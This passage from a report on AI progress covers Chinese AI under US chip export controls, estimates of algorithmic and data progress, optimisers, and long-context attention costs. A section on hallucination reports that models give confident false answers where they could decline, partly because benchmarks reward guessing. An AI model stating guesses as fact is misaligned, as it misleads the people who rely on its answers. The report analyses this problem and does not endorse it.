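The cost argument may still prove right later. At 3.5-fold growth a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $150 billion in four years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that investment by five of the largest cloud companies was about to exceed the cash from their operations, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to increase it further. If training budgets stopped growing, compute for the largest runs would grow by about 50% a year instead of fivefold, mainly because chips would become cheaper.

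## Chinese AI under chip export controls

In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China. Chinese companies still wanted to train large models, so anyone in China who could make such chips or manage with fewer of them stood to gain much more than before. Both forces in Acemoglu's theory applied, since scarcity favoured methods that save chips, and Chinese chip designers gained a large home market without their strongest foreign competitor.

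The export controls have a flaw as a natural experiment that an ageing population doesn't, because they also restrict the machines and memory that Chinese firms need to make their own chips. In the success-rate model, they raised the reward for chipmaking, V, but lowered the technical opportunity, *a*. Software engineers lost only some of the chips they use for experiments, so one would expect them to respond faster than chipmakers.

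*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky et al., 2026) dates the three main rounds of controls to October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. The table adds later changes up to January 2026.

| Date | Change in US rules |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on chips that exceed limits on both calculation speed and the speed of their links to other chips, and on advanced chipmaking equipment |
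| October 2023 | New limits ignore link speed, which stops sales of Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links |
| December 2024 | Controls extend to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking tools |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20, a much weaker chip it designed for China |
| Summer 2025 | H20 sales may resume if Nvidia pays the government 15% of the revenue |
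| January 2026 | Officials start to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case |

The Chinese government has added restrictions of its own. In 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying H20s, which protected demand for domestic chips.

### Getting by with fewer chips

The best-documented response came from DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. That December it released DeepSeek-V3, trained on H800 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how the laboratory saved compute and memory.

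V3 is a mixture of experts, meaning that most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six calculations per token for each weight in use, so V3 needed roughly

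6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

Using every weight for every token would have taken 18 times as much computation. The true saving is smaller, because a model that used all its weights would also perform better.

DeepSeek also compressed the model's record of the conversation. A language model normally stores a set of numbers for every earlier token so that it can refer back to that token. At V3's size, the standard method would store 32,768 numbers per token in each of 61 layers. V3 stores 576 and reconstructs what it needs from those. At 16 bits per number, the record of a 100,000-token conversation takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 400.

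DeepSeek used eight-bit numbers for most multiplications during training. It gave each small block of numbers its own scale and added up the results at higher precision. In its tests, this changed the training error by less than 0.25%.

The DeepSeek method that most closely fits the export rules is scheduling work so that chips calculate while data moves between them. Slow links between chips were the H800's main handicap, and a mixture-of-experts model needs those links to send tokens to whichever chips hold the right experts.

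Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours, or just under two months on 2,048 chips. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, that comes to about $5.6 million. The figure became famous, but it leaves out salaries and all earlier research and test runs. It also doesn't reflect what DeepSeek paid for its chips. At $30,000 each, 2,048 of them would cost more than $60 million.

DeepSeek's V4 models followed in April 2026, with what The Decoder calls the company's first new architecture since V3. The *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) report describes two kinds of layer that further shorten the record of the conversation. One merges every four tokens into a single entry and uses only the most relevant entries (1,024 in the larger model, V4-Pro). The other merges every 128 tokens into a single entry and uses all the entries. Both also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

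DeepSeek estimates that in a conversation of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the calculation per token and 10% of the conversation memory that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. The savings are much smaller in short conversations, where most of the calculation involves the weights, because V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights per token, compared with 37 billion for V3.2.

The smaller model, V4-Flash, is better evidence of progress in training. It uses 13 billion weights per token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ calculations by the formula above. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10²⁴ for V3.2. When DeepSeek compared the two models before their final training, V4-Flash scored higher on 17 of 24 tests, though it did worse on one of the main coding tests and one of the main mathematics tests. DeepSeek attributes the improvement to better data as well as better design.

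Other Chinese companies also worked within the rules. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports that Tencent used efficient methods to run its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. The H20 does only about 15% as many calculations per second as the H100, but its memory bandwidth is slightly higher, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

### Making the chips at home

Progress in hardware has been slower. Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, does about 800 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, around a third as many as Nvidia's GB300, and has 40% of the GB300's memory bandwidth. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its 384-chip CloudMatrix system has about 1.7 times the computing power of a previous-generation Nvidia system with 72 chips, but uses almost four times the electricity.

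China's output of AI chips is also limited. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some analysts expected several times as many, and American officials have an interest in showing that the controls work.

Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to expose the same layer of a chip repeatedly with deep ultraviolet light. This was enough to produce an advanced phone chip in 2023, which surprised many in Washington. But each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of error. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's 910C AI processors were usable, up from 20% a year earlier.

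Even the older kind of machine comes mostly from ASML. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reports that a state-owned Shanghai company planned to build about five of these machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML sold well over 100 of its own in 2024. The Chinese machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's.

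Memory may be an even tighter bottleneck. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that the Chinese company CXMT could make about two million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026. Each Huawei 910C needs eight stacks, so that would be enough for about 250,000 chips. Huawei has announced memory of its own design for its next generation of chips.

The most ambitious project is a Chinese EUV machine. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype in Shenzhen that former ASML engineers completed in early 2025. It generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip by December 2025. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

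Five years would be quick, since ASML needed 18 to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. The Chinese team started with advantages: it knew that the method works, hired people who had made it work, and could take apart older ASML machines. Its main difficulty is the optics. ASML's supplier Zeiss takes months to make the mirrors, and Chinese researchers have struggled to obtain comparable ones.

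More recent news is consistent with the later date. In October 2026, a start-up showed an EUV light source in Shanghai that it said was 90% Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. The company claims more than 100 hours of continuous operation, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). But the light source produces only about 15 watts, while ASML needed 250 for volume production.

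### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It compares them on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, and the average gap was eight points. Its previous estimate was three months and seven points. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, and three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released a model that scored 159.4.

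The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models in 2025. The lag was longest in a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as a closed model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse.

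Other estimates of the gap are similar. DeepSeek itself suggests that V4-Pro's reasoning is three to six months behind. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. But The Decoder reports that in a joint British and American test, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at exploiting software flaws.

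Neither headline figure measures the effect of the export controls. Epoch AI compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese with American ones. The best open models are mostly Chinese, but China's closed models aren't counted on the open side. AISI tested only hacking skills. Both estimates use release dates, so they miss any model a company has built but not released.

They also don't measure how many customers a company can serve, which is where a shortage of chips should hurt most. A developer can build an excellent model and still lack the chips to run enough copies of it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset and China about 15%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of China's total, so that comparison is rough too.

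### Other explanations for the small lag

Chinese laboratories probably had more compute than the rules suggest, in which case less of their success came from using chips efficiently. Companies bought H800s while sales to China were still legal. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that Huawei obtained more than two million processors from TSMC through intermediaries. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The rules of 2022–2024 also let Chinese companies rent chips in other countries.

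Chinese developers could also train their models on the outputs of better American ones. This method, called distillation, lets a developer skip some of the research that went into the better model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports the export controls. Its figures don't show how much the exchanges improved the companies' models.

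State funding matters most for hardware. Reuters reports that China has offered foreign-trained chip experts signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000. The Shanghai company that makes the deep ultraviolet machines has registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) from two state shareholders. The lithography effort is therefore better evidence of what a determined government can do than of what a market would fund.

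The controls also reduced some of the rewards for innovation. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) suggests that Chinese companies that focused on the American market had less reason to innovate once that market shrank.

### Did efficiency grow faster in China?

Jin and colleagues found that the number of Chinese papers on saving compute rose relative to the number of American ones after the first export controls in October 2022. They counted papers by author and measured the difference between the two countries' totals, not the share of each country's research. China's output of AI papers was already growing quickly, so the difference could widen without any change in emphasis. ChatGPT also appeared less than two months after the controls and gave researchers everywhere a new reason to study efficient language models. A count of papers doesn't show how much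 compute anyone saved.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute allow a more direct comparison, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ calculations) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, US | March 2023 | 21 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic, US | February 2025 | 33 | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | DeepSeek, China | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142.2 |
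| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba, China | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek, China | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |

The Chinese models get better results from the same compute. Three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, the updated R1 matched it with about an eighth of the compute. Alibaba's model also outscored OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which used the same amount. But OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to be cheap to run, so it uses only about 5 billion weights per token, compared with 22 billion for Alibaba's model.

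These scores do not show that efficiency has grown faster in China. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose 16 points in just under two years, while compute rose by about 60%. From DeepSeek's R1 to V3.2, it rose four points in six months on nearly the same compute. Both work out at about eight points a year. However, these are only two pairs of models from different periods, and the uncertainty in each DeepSeek score is larger than the gain between them. Higher efficiency with similar growth would be expected if Chinese companies follow closely behind and don't have to find out for themselves what works.

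Prices are even less conclusive. For hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran V4-Pro through another provider, so the actual computing cost may differ. Part of the gap between $12.50 and $0.28 is efficiency, and part may be Anthropic's profit margin.

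Many of the methods originated outside China. Google researchers published a large mixture-of-experts language model in 2017, and Nvidia designed the H100 to work with eight-bit numbers. DeepSeek publishes its improvements along with its model weights, so American companies can adopt whatever the chip shortage led it to discover. If they do, efficiency could improve equally fast in both countries even if the export controls had sped up progress.

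## Progress and remaining barriers in AI algorithms

Better algorithms make AI cheaper even on the same chips. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. Researchers measure the effect of a single innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute would be needed to get the same result without it. Estimates of the total rate of progress range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year, and researchers also disagree about how much of that progress came from new ideas.

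### Measuring progress from past models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that had scores on standard collections of text. The score is the loss, L, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. They fitted an equation of this form:

L = (A/N^α)·e^(−a·t) + (B/D^β)·e^(−b·t)

N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of tokens it was trained on, t is the time in years, and the other letters are constants. The fractions describe how larger models and more data reduce the loss. The exponential terms capture whatever else improved over time. Since training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, Ho and colleagues could convert *a* and *b* into a yearly saving in compute.

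One study found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval about 5 to 14 months). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the accumulated gain in efficiency at about 22,000-fold.

The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, but they don't. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, for example, the equation can attribute the effect of compute to methods, or the reverse. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author also worked on the 2024 paper, accepts that progress may have been as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated.

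### Rebuilding the gain from its parts

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, which remove one component of a system to measure what it contributes. On a small model, most of the changes they tested saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain over the kind of network researchers used before 2017, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Such a shortfall would arise if several changes partly fixed the same problem. Even when the researchers included generous estimates from other research for changes they couldn't test, such as better data, the total stayed below 100-fold.

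Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether some innovations help more as compute grows. They trained two kinds of network at several sizes. The LSTM, the older kind, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. After subtracting a minimum loss that no model can beat, the remaining loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. To keep up with a transformer that gets ten times more compute, an LSTM therefore needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times more. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute thus multiplies its efficiency advantage by about 2.4.

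The second change that matters more at larger scale is a better balance between data and model size. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times as much compute would use about 29 times as many weights but only 3.5 times as much data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow about tenfold for the same increase in compute. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following the 2020 rule would have taken 1.2 times the necessary compute in a training run of 10²⁰ calculations, but 18 times the necessary compute in a run of 10²⁴.

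The table shows the reconstructed gains for a model trained with 1.3 × 10²² calculations, a typical amount for notable models in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the last column compares their logarithms.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of data and model size | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
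| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The first two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total gain is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the gap might reflect better data, many small innovations or errors in the estimates.

Those errors could be large. The transformers in the scaling experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. Epoch AI describes the result as a heroic extrapolation over about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Few researchers have tried to scale up the LSTM, and better settings might also narrow its disadvantage.

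If the result holds, much of what looks like a stream of discoveries comes from applying two old ones at ever larger scale. The measured rate of progress then depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of growing transformers that all use the mixture-of-experts design. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers of the same size.

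### Did commercial rewards produce the two large changes?

Both changes came from laboratories owned or funded by large companies. The transformer's inventors were working on machine translation, which Google already offered as a product. They wanted a network that could process all the words of a sentence at once, because an LSTM reads them one by one and leaves much of a chip idle. Google had a practical use for the work and could afford it, but it published the design, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it within a year. Google can't have published it mainly because it expected to keep most of the value.

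The case for incentives is somewhat stronger for the rebalancing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post whose author disclaims expertise in training language models, suggests that the correction came late because the error mattered little until training runs became huge. Finding it also required expensive experiments, in which DeepMind trained more than 400 models. On this account, the reward for finding the error grew with the size of the runs, and somebody found it soon after it became costly.

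Both changes came before ChatGPT, though, so the present spending boom cannot have caused them. The best candidate for a comparable advance during the boom is training models to reason at length before they answer, which OpenAI introduced commercially in 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this improved early reasoning models as much as ten times more pretraining compute would have (pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, on large amounts of text). But longer reasoning makes each answer more expensive, so part of the cost moves from training to use.

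### Better data

Another explanation for fast progress is that developers improved their training data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues this in the essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and to examples written by experts or by other models. Commercial incentives are easy to see here. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, which sells training data, has had more than $1 billion in revenue.

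In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han compared the gains from better training data with those from better recipes for building models. They took one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on the combinations. Better data gave a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency, and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave a measured gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is less than the product of the two separate gains, but Patel and Han still consider the gains mostly independent. In their tests at one level of compute, the sum of a separate effect for each recipe and each collection explained 88% of the variation in scores.

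Patel and Han warn that clean data may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from almost anything. Their benchmarks were mostly easy multiple-choice questions, and their experiments could not detect improvements that help only at large scale. They also point out that most of the data progress came from filtering the same finite stock of web pages more carefully. They didn't test model-written data, which might extend that stock.

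### From threefold to sixtyfold a year

Estimates for the years since 2023 are higher, partly because many of them measure how little compute a developer needs to catch up with an existing model. When the developer uses distillation, the usual count of training compute leaves out the compute that went into the model being distilled, so copying looks like an algorithmic gain.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) identified, for several levels of capability, the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. Lines through these points implied a median improvement of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold improvement the following year, with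 an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

Such lines often rest on only a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that if that pace continued for a year, the gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method and found yearly gains from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but describes the method as quite unreliable.

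*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separated efficiency gains shared by all developers from those particular to one company or model. It compared 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of that period, or about 3.5-fold a year. Individual models varied far more in efficiency. Even within the same company, after allowing for release date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

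Compute explained 80–90% of the best models' performance. The exact share is doubtful because it assumes that training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold from Meta's Llama 2 to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Llama 2 took about 8 × 10²³ calculations to train, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10²⁷, or 60 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute. If it was much lower, algorithms and data explain more of the performance.

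| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, better recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstructed gain, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Published models, 2012–2023 | About threefold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | About 3.5-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Direct comparisons of models | About tenfold |
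| MIRI | Cheapest models to catch up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Epoch AI's author guesses tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold, and says his guess could easily change from day to day. The lower figures better reflect what new training methods achieve by themselves, while the higher ones may apply to a company that follows close behind the leaders.

Estimates from inside the industry can also count the same gain twice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a hypothetical example of how such a figure could be too high, in which a company buys more chips but the larger cluster uses only 40% of its capacity, down from the usual 60%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company may call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but any estimate of its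 added computing power that assumes 60% use already includes that gain.

### The price of a fixed capability

The prices customers pay reflect the combined effect of better algorithms, cheaper chips and competition. Here too, the measured rate of progress depends on which benchmark and score are held constant. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* compared the price per token of models that reached given scores on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores studied, the rate ranged from ninefold to 900-fold a year.

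A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to run if it uses many more tokens to reach its answer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) therefore measured the cost of running whole benchmarks. Among the models with the best results for their cost, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. One OpenAI model used 43 million tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, and a newer one used 5 million to reach a similar score that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year.

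*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a much slower decline. It relates the list prices of a wide range of models to a capability score estimated from many benchmarks. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at a given capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%). The average price of models on sale rose slightly over the same period because developers kept releasing more capable models at similar prices. A customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model can therefore save much more than the trend in average prices suggests.

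OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. By early 2026, the programmer Andrej Karpathy could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly divides this reduction into four factors: sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from software that uses the chips better, and eightfold from better data. These factors are guesses, but they illustrate how moderate improvements can multiply into a large one.

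### Optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that changes a model's weights after each batch of training examples. A better optimiser could save compute in every training run, and switching to it takes little code. Pretraining accounted for more than 95% of DeepSeek-V3's training cost (Wen, Hall and colleagues, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, 2025). Even a 1.1-fold speed-up would save 9% of that compute, and 1% of the largest companies' computing is worth billions of dollars a year. Yet most developers still relied on Adam, a method from 2014, or its close variant AdamW.

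AdamW changes each weight, w, as follows:

w_new = w − η·m/(√v + ε) − η·λ·w

The gradient measures how a small change in a weight would affect the error. *m* is a running average of recent gradients and *v* is a running average of their squares, so large gradients don't automatically cause huge steps. The learning rate, η, sets the overall step size, λ pulls the weights gently towards zero, and ε prevents division by zero.

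Researchers proposed many replacements for AdamW and often claimed that these trained models twice as fast. Wen and colleagues tested ten of them against AdamW and found that many of the claims came from unfair comparisons. In a widely used recipe based on GPT-3, changing AdamW's learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast. An inventor who tuned the new method carefully but left AdamW at its usual settings could report a twofold speedup even if the new method was no faster than a well-tuned AdamW.

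No rival optimizer outperformed a well-tuned AdamW by more than a factor of 1.4. The best, including Muon, treat each layer's weights as a table instead of adjusting every weight separately. Muon takes the average gradient for the table and evens out its strength in different directions, so that a few dominant patterns don't crowd out the others. Muon's advantage shrank from 1.3–1.4-fold in models with about 0.1 billion weights to 1.1-fold in models with 1.2 billion.

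Later work disputes how much the advantage of optimizers such as Muon over AdamW shrinks as models grow. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) attributes the decline to settings that suit small models but not larger ones. With rules for adjusting those settings, Muon and two similar methods stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion weights. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again found a gain of only about 10% for standard Muon at 1.2 billion weights, but a modified version kept a gain of 20–30%, and its lead grew with longer training.

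These figures mostly measure how much data a model needs, but Muon also takes longer per step. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), image models with 1.3 to 15 billion weights reached a lower final loss with Muon, but they reached intermediate losses in less time with AdamW. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that Muon won all 20 paired comparisons on equal data, while AdamW led on language models when the test measured training time. The basic version of Muon used in that paper took up more than half of the training time. Wen and colleagues note that careful programming can reduce the extra work to less than 10%, so this part of the barrier looks like an ordinary engineering problem.

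Some of the largest developers have now switched. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, with a variant of Muon, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports using Muon too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes replacing Adam in several parts of the model where it had remained, which saves memory. So money and effort did displace Adam at some companies, but only after about a decade. Its replacement was a moderate improvement, and the many exaggerated claims had made it harder to recognise. Small experiments gave quick but misleading results about large models, while a full-scale comparison would have cost as much as a second training run.

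### The cost of long texts

The transformer's attention mechanism is its greatest strength, but it takes a lot of computation. It compares each token with every token before it, so a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons in each attention calculation. A text of 8,000 tokens needs 32 million comparisons. A text 16 times as long, with 128,000 tokens, needs 8.2 billion, or 256 (16²) times as many.

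Total computation rises less steeply than attention at first because the rest of the work grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Suppose a standard transformer represents each token by d numbers and the text has n tokens. In each layer, processing a token takes about 24d² calculations with the weights and, averaged over the text, about 2nd for attention. The two are equal when n = 12d, which is about 98,000 tokens if d is 8,192. Attention takes more computation than the rest in longer texts. Few customers needed to process texts that long in 2020, but AI agents that work through large collections of documents or code now do.

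In 2020, researchers at Google and Facebook proposed several approximations, including Reformer, Linformer and Performer, whose computation grew only in proportion to the length of the text or slightly faster. Few large language models adopted them. FlashAttention (2022) was more successful. It kept every comparison, so the amount of computation still grew much faster than the text, but it rearranged the work so that chips moved much less data to and from memory. This made training up to three times as fast without changing the results.

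Several ways of avoiding part of it are now in use:

- Some models limit most or half of their layers to nearby tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss models alternate between layers that see only the last 128 tokens and layers that see the whole text.
- DeepSeek's V4 models compare each token with merged groups of earlier tokens.
- Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 use ordinary attention in only a minority of layers. The other layers carry forward a summary of fixed size, much as an LSTM did, so their cost grows in proportion to the text.

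All of these designs still use some attention. *DeepSeek-V4* is still based on the transformer. In the layers where it merges every 128 tokens into one entry, the last token of a million-token text is compared with about 7,800 entries instead of a million. Making the text 16 times longer still requires about 256 times as many comparisons in those layers, although merging makes the number 128 times lower at any given length.

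The Chinese company MiniMax tried a more efficient form of attention and then gave it up. Its M1 model, released in June 2025, had seven of every eight layers use a form of attention whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. Its M2 model, released that October, returned to full attention in every layer. MiniMax said that the more efficient method's weaknesses had appeared in larger models, on problems that needed several steps of reasoning, and that the supporting software was immature. The method stores earlier text in a summary of fixed size, which has to discard something as the text grows, and a developer can't always predict which detail a later question will require. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the attention designs of their leading models, so the industry may have moved further than the public record shows.

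### False statements by models

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Reducing these errors would be worth a great deal to companies that sell AI to lawyers, doctors and banks, who otherwise have to check its answers. The errors have become less common but remain frequent on difficult questions.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that 4.8% of GPT-5's answers contained a major factual error when the model reasoned first, compared with 22% for its predecessor o3. The prompts were typical of those ChatGPT users write, and the models could search the web. Results were worse that October, when journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from four popular assistants. Of those answers, 45% had a significant problem, often with the sources, and 20% contained major inaccuracies.

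Without web search, the errors are much more common. The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models 6,000 hard factual questions and lets them decline to answer. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered about 54% correctly, more than any other model at the time, but it gave false answers to 88% of the rest instead of declining. Anthropic's smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku answered far fewer questions correctly, but gave false answers to just over a quarter of the rest. A model that answers more questions correctly is therefore not necessarily better at declining those it can't answer.

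*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, explains why these errors persist. Three of the four work at OpenAI. Their first argument is that pretraining produces errors because some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

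Their second argument is that most benchmarks create an incentive to guess, because they give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right can expect p points from guessing and none from saying "I don't know", so guessing has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers compete on these scores, and their efforts to raise them also tend to reward confident guesses.

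OpenAI reported that, on a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. A later model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Ranking the two by correct answers alone would put the older model first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and his co-authors propose a penalty for wrong answers. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold, t, and a mistake would cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then

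p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, each mistake costs three points, so a model that is only 50% sure should expect to lose a point by answering. Artificial Analysis already subtracts points for wrong answers in its test.

This case is unusual because one incentive helps sustain a barrier that another should remove. Paying customers want reliable answers, but high benchmark scores attract customers in the first place. Changing how benchmarks are scored would solve only part of the problem. A model needs a good estimate of the probability that its answer is correct before it can decide when to decline to answer, and users may dislike an assistant that declines half their questions. Developers have therefore also worked around the barrier by letting models look facts up, which helps when a reliable source contains the answer and the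 model reads it correctly.

### Small gains at Google

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on problems where the reward is clear and a computer can test each attempt. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. DeepMind described the results in May 2025, and all the figures below are the company's own.

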